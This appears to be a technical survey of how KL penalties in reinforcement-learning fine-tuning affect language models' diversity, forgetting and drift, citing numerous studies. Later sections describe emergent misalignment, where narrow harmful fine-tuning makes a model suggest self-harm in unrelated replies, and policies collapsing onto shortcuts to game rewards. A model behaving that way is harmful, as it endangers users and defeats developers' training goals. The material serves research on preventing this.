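GRPO without a penalty raised single-try accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, but it solved 11 fewer problems within 256 tries than the untrained model, which caught up with it at about 16 tries. Training made many problems of medium difficulty easy but a number of hard ones unsolvable. On one problem, all 16 sampled proofs were identical. Small values of α avoided the loss of solved problems but raised single-try accuracy less.

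Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity. The results support that only indirectly, because the GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so its objective did not favor the filtered model over any other set of correct proofs. The run with a reverse KL penalty of 0.1 kept its coverage, which fits Korbak and colleagues' view better, but it may have done so simply because it changed less. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000, which turns one success in 256 tries into a success rate of 99%. If training had reached that policy and the improvement had carried over to the test problems, the model would have solved at least 85% of them on the first try, but it solved only 61%.

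Other work also recommends changing the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL reinforces the first good solution that training finds, and approximates forward KL with a target built from each group of sampled answers. According to Dymetman, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) found that forward KL and a related divergence improved both single-try accuracy and success over many tries. These results needn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because a different divergence can stop a policy from dropping answers that the reference already gave, even if it does nothing to make rare answers more common.

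Developers sometimes know the exact distribution they want. For these cases, *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often the policy produces each outcome and rewards the policy for matching the target frequencies. Its reverse KL version has to smooth the target because a target probability of zero would make the divergence infinite, as it does for the filtered model.

### Common answers that grow faster

Sinha and colleagues trace the collapse to the average reward itself. They analyse a policy with one adjustable score per response, where the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient ascent on E[r] raises the score of response i at the rate p_i · a_i, where p_i is its probability and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The odds of two responses therefore change at the rate

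d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and one wrong answer has the other 70%. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the score of the more common one rises twice as fast. Solving the equation numerically shows that the odds between them grow from 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1 when the policy is 90% correct, and to about 14 to 1 when it is 99% correct. The filtered model would keep them at 2 to 1.

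Whether collapse occurs depends on the optimization algorithm and the KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable regardless of both. Under natural gradient flow, the idealized training that Tan and Hong analysed, each log probability changes at the rate a_i, without the factor p_i, so the odds between two equally good answers stay the same. The theorem also covers only the average reward. With a KL penalty in the objective, an answer that has become too common has a lower corrected reward than the others, and the odds eventually return to 2 to 1.

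That return can take so long that the training run may well end first. When the odds have drifted from 2:1 to 14:1, the two corrected rewards differ by β · log 7, which is only about 0.002 at β = 0.001. This slowness would also explain why Dymetman's policy collapsed at small β even though the network could represent the filtered model, and why a gentler start helped.

In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, training missed its target in this way. On a small grid, 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, and both outcomes earn the same reward. An entropy bonus on whole paths would make all successful paths equally likely, so B would account for 17% of successes. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early but ended up reaching A almost every time.

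Their remedy divides an outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears in the sampled group, which cancels the factor p_i. They tested it on three kinds of problem with many valid answers and measured what share of those answers the trained policy could produce. All methods included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
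| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean rules that fit observed traits | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, but the correction changes both the target and the training path, so they don't show which of the two mattered. Without a KL penalty, the new target makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This works well with a checker that returns 1 or 0, since all correct answers become equally likely. It is less suited to preference rewards, because comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for outcomes A, B and C would give C a probability of 67%, while rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would give it 50%. The correction also has no effect when every outcome in a group appears only once, as happens with differently worded essays, unless someone decides which essays count as the same.

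Results on molecule design are even harder to interpret. GX-Chen and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both tried to improve REINVENT, a standard method for generating candidate drugs, on a task called ALL-AMIDE. In GX-Chen and colleagues' study, unmodified REINVENT found 5,433 good molecules, and MARA raised that number by about 4%. In Sinha and colleagues' study, unmodified REINVENT found 1 at the same reward threshold, and their correction raised that to 1,478. The baselines differ too much for the two improvements to be compared.

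### Telling a bad target from a missed one

When a checker returns 1 or 0, researchers can test without further training whether the target itself lacks variety. They can sample many answers from the reference, discard the wrong ones, and compare the variety of the rest with that of the trained policy's correct answers. If both are equally narrow, the target is the cause, and developers have to change the rewards or the reference. If the filtered answers are more varied, training has missed the target. For graded rewards, researchers can weight the samples by exp(r/β) instead of discarding any, although this becomes unreliable at small β.

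If training has missed the target, a second comparison can show why. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the reference on the filtered answers and compute J for both the copy and the policy trained with reinforcement learning. If the copy has the higher J, the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning found. If the copy has the lower J, they could train it further with reinforcement learning. If its policy then narrows while J rises, that would support Dymetman's account, in which the network can't represent the target and the best policy it can represent is narrow.

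Kruszewski and colleagues propose a related experiment that raises α gradually during training. If the final policy keeps more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the path of training affects variety. If both end up equally narrow, the network's limits are the more likely cause of the lost variety.

No experiment described here has done all this with a large model. Choosing between 1 and 2 would be an easy task to start with, since the reference's odds are easy to measure. Research on reasoning still needs a long run with a small but nonzero β and the penalty in the reward, where its gradient is correct. Most existing comparisons use either no penalty or GRPO's version, whose ideal solution isn't the tilted distribution.

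## Drift from pretrained behaviour

Drift is any change in the starting model's behaviour or abilities that preference training did not aim at, including a loss of variety. For example, a model trained to solve mathematics problems may get worse at translation, which researchers call forgetting. A penalty for leaving the reference measures only part of what the model does, so it may not prevent all drift.

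### What the penalty measures

J averages the divergence only over the training prompts and the new policy's responses to them. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, two policies that respond identically to those problems have the same J, even if one of them can no longer translate into French. The penalty limits changes in translation only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share.

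Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trace forgetting to this mismatch. They prove that if rewards on an old task lie between 0 and 1, the average reward there can fall by at most √(D/2), where D is the forward KL from the old policy to the new one, measured over whole responses to the old task's prompts. If D is 0.02 nats, the reward can fall by at most 0.1, but at 2 nats the bound is 1, which is the full range of the reward. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

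Even on the training prompts, a rare but serious change adds very little to the penalty. Suppose the policy raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales down all other responses equally. The divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

Suppose optimization raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change lowers J by about 0.0006, so the change raises J overall if the harmful response scores more than about 0.6 higher than the others. A service that answers a million such prompts a day would then give the response about 1,000 times a day instead of once. The penalty would be the same for an equal change in the probability of a badly formatted response, because the divergence depends only on probabilities.

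KL divergence is still more sensitive to rare responses than some alternatives. Total variation distance, which adds up changes in probability and ignores their ratios, counts this change the same as a move from 50% to 50.1%. Under KL divergence, the rare change is about 3,000 times as large as the common one. Cohen and colleagues argue that a limit on total variation would give bad results even if the reference imitated trustworthy people perfectly.

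### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

The penalty is computed only on the training prompts, but divergence on the new task may still predict how behaviour changes on other prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

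One study examined what predicts forgetting, using a task small enough to train to completion many times. A network first learned to classify images of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even image. It was then trained further on the digits alone, and the study measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%. In the study's language models, forward KL explained 71%.

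Divergence and forgetting could be correlated only because aggressive training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment that changed the labels directly. They worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest in KL to the original network's answers, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning also gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning, so the answers a network learned to produce mattered more than the training algorithm.

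The researchers still can't explain why divergence on one task should damage performance on another. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments. A small divergence on the training prompts is a useful warning sign that developers can measure with little compute, but it can't replace tests of the abilities they want to keep.

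### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. Their supervised runs used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Gain, supervised | Drop, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
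|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty was not the main reason. GRPO gave similar results with β = 0.05 and β = 0 for every model and task, except for the Llama models on instruction following. But β = 0.05 is a weak penalty when rewards are 0 or 1, so these results are little evidence about stronger penalties.

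Both teams credit on-policy data, meaning responses the current model generates. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses the model already generates often enough to appear in a batch, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the supplied answers, however unlikely the model was to generate them.

For example, suppose a reference policy gives two correct answers 20% and 10% of the time and wrong answers nearly all the rest. It gives a third correct answer, worded as another model would word it, once in a million times. Several policies then solve the problem, at very different distances from the reference:

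| Policy after training | KL from the reference, nats |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.20 |
| 99% correct, with odds of 14 to 1 between the common answers | 1.34 |
| Always the most common correct answer | 1.61 |
| Always the second correct answer | 2.30 |
| Always the other model's answer | 13.8 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 1 or 0 ends at the correct policy closest to its start in reverse KL. That policy is the filtered model, if the network can represent it. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't match this result exactly, because it raises the probability of common answers faster than that of rare ones, as in the second row. But even if the policy collapses completely onto the most common answer, it stays far closer to the reference than it would if it imitated the other model.

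Training samples drawn from the model need to be refreshed as it changes. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the initial model had generated. Ideally, this would have reproduced the initial model's distribution restricted to correct answers, but the fine-tuned models forgot a great deal. A likely reason is that a network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of answers learns those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to remove most of the forgetting.

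Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model whose output is a mixture of an old behaviour, with share w, and a new one. Suppose the two never produce the same output and the model can already produce both perfectly. Supervised training on new examples alone then has the loss

log[1/(1 − w)]

which is lowest at w = 0. The old behaviour disappears even though keeping it would require no new learning. Minimizing reverse KL from a target in which the old behaviour has a share α gives w = α instead.

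But this second result depends on the target as well as the sampling. If the target contained none of the old behaviour, reverse KL would remove it too. The paper finds that a recent on-policy method that favours high rewards can also lose the old behaviour unless its KL penalty is strong enough. On-policy sampling therefore explains why a model reaches high reward without moving far from its starting policy, but a penalty is still needed to keep behaviour that the reward disfavours.

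### When the penalty helps and when it blocks learning

The need for a penalty is clearer when developers train a model on several tasks in turn, because small changes can add up. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on five tasks involving images, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task right after training on it and again at the end:

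| Method | Average accuracy right after training | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Their method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting here, though less than supervised fine-tuning did. The KL penalty preserved some accuracy at this model size, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across three model sizes. Their method, which builds on a different reinforcement learning algorithm, penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Choosing the protected weights at random gave almost no benefit.

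The direction of the KL divergence may also matter. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, trained models on mathematics and then on general chat. On its scale, 100 means a model kept its mathematics score and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. For models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, forward KL scored 71, 73 and 45, while reverse KL scored 68, 26 and −340. The negative score means the penalized model lost more than the unpenalized one, although the scale exaggerates differences where the unpenalized model lost little. Forward KL probably did better because it grows quickly when a policy stops giving the reference's usual responses.

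A reference can also stand in the way of learning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. They prove that where training settles, the probability of moving to point k is either zero or proportional to

π0(k) · exp(p(k)/β)

where p(k) is the chance that the current policy completes a valid path after moving to k. At β = 0.2, suppose only one move can lead to the goal and the policy always finishes the path after making it. If the reference makes that move 30% of the time, the trained policy makes it 98% of the time. If the reference makes it 1% of the time, the trained policy makes it only 60% of the time. And if the policy then finishes the path only half the time, the figure drops to 11%. A weak reference therefore does damage twice,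 since errors later in the path also reduce the reward for a good early move.

In their experiments, the model without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training routes. Its responses then became less varied, and further training lowered its accuracy on new routes. A penalty prevented much of this but lowered training accuracy and limited gains on new routes. The theorem explains why other teams reach opposite conclusions about the penalty. The penalty preserves ability when the reference already gives good responses fairly often, but it blocks learning when the task requires responses the reference almost never gives.

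### Penalties and data from other prompts

If the problem is that J omits other prompts, developers can add them to training. OpenAI did a version of this in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Alongside reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, OpenAI kept training the model to predict pretraining text. That text covers far more subjects than the preference prompts, so training on it directly protects abilities that the preference data never exercises.

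*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of using old data during fine-tuning. One trains the model to predict the old text, and the other uses a KL penalty to penalize changes in the model's predictions on that text. The KL penalty led to slightly less forgetting. It also worked when text generated by the model replaced the old data, which helps developers who adapt someone else's model, since they often don't have its training data. These results come from single runs with a strong penalty.

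A penalty on the new task's data has worked less well in supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added reverse KL from the original model while training an 8-billion-parameter model on financial and science questions. Small coefficients left forgetting almost unchanged, and larger ones could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. The two papers used different models and tasks, but they suggest that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of divergence.

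In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model, if 10% of the examples in supervised training show the old behaviour, the best policy also shows it 10% of the time. In training with reverse KL, old examples don't change the best policy, but they keep the old behaviour in every batch so that training doesn't lose it by chance.

Developers can also average the trained model's weights with the reference model's. This needs no old data and affects every prompt at once. But averaging the weights does not average the policies, so developers have to test how much of the new skill and the old abilities the model retains at each mixing ratio.

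### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Drift can also add unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The penalty used the original chat model as its reference and the same harmful training data as its prompts. Another language model then judged how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, both to general questions and within the trained area:

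| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Trained area, no penalty | Trained area, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the broad misalignment, even though it was never computed on general questions, because the model uses the same weights to answer them. But it also removed between 31% and 62% of what the model learned from the data within the data's own subject area. The answers there were harmful, but if a company used the penalty in a fine-tuning service, it would also remove some of the useful behaviour that customers' data was meant to teach.

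In tests on harmless tasks, the penalty did the most damage when the task contradicted the reference policy's habits, which fits the result of Wang and colleagues. The penalty did no harm when the model simplified algebraic expressions whose symbols had their usual meanings. When researchers swapped the meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy never rose above 1%, the same as without any training. But the penalty slightly improved answers to questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a penalty with β = 0.1 reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

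Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer an explanation for why the misbehaviour spreads. General misalignment fits the training data better than narrow misalignment and is less sensitive to small changes in the model, so ordinary training reaches it first. Adding a KL loss makes the model learn to give harmful answers in only one area, but according to the researchers' post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the model reverts to general misalignment if training continues without the KL term. Developers who use the penalty to keep a behaviour narrow therefore can't drop it late in training the way some reasoning projects do.

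Studies disagree about whether mixing extra data into training works better than a KL penalty. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven defences that used a small amount of data showing aligned behaviour. Mixing that data into training did not prevent misalignment, while a KL penalty measured on it did better than more sophisticated methods. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in ordinary instructions with answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. Adding 5% of such data reduced broad misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% without weakening what the model learned in the area it was trained on. Randomly chosen data was less reliable and often made answers less coherent. The results may therefore differ because of how each team selected its data, although most of Kaczér and colleagues'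 scores come from single runs.

### The reference's faults

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's mistakes as well as its abilities. Suppose 30% of a model's otherwise good medical answers contain an outdated claim, and the reward model gives these answers the same scores as the others. Responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy, so the optimal policy still includes the claim in 30% of such answers at every β.

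Faults that do lower the reward become rarer but keep their relative frequencies. The Meituan team separates the divergence into changes in the success rate, the mix of correct answers, and the mix of wrong ones. Their method penalizes only the second, since that is enough to preserve the variety of correct answers. Its ideal policy is the filtered model at any positive β. On the chat task, the method scored higher than either full KL penalty at two of the three model sizes, and it kept slightly more mathematics ability than forward KL at all three. The method needs a checker or a score threshold to decide which answers are correct, so it can't remove faults that pass this check.

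The reference can also contain shortcuts that training later exploits. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint, with that checkpoint as the reference, and found that a reverse KL penalty did not prevent performance from later declining. Performance fell even faster when the original base model was the reference. A policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts while incurring only a small penalty if the reference already uses them. For example, if shortcuts make up 5% of the reference's responses, a policy that uses only shortcuts can have a reverse KL of just about 3 nats from the reference.

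Under the Bayesian reading, the policy is correct to keep the outdated medical claim, because the reward provided no evidence against it and the posterior should therefore match the prior. But developers who know the claim is outdated have information that the prior lacks. They should correct the reference or change the reward to penalize the claim. Lowering β would do neither, and it would also weaken the constraint that helps preserve accurate knowledge.

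The same reasoning limits how far back developers should go to find a more varied reference. The penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments worked because its reference was a chat model that had already learned to avoid harmful answers. A purely pretrained model has not learned this, and Soligo et al. found that general misalignment affects predictions of pretraining text more than narrow misalignment does. A penalty toward such a model would pull the policy back toward behaviour that later training was meant to remove.
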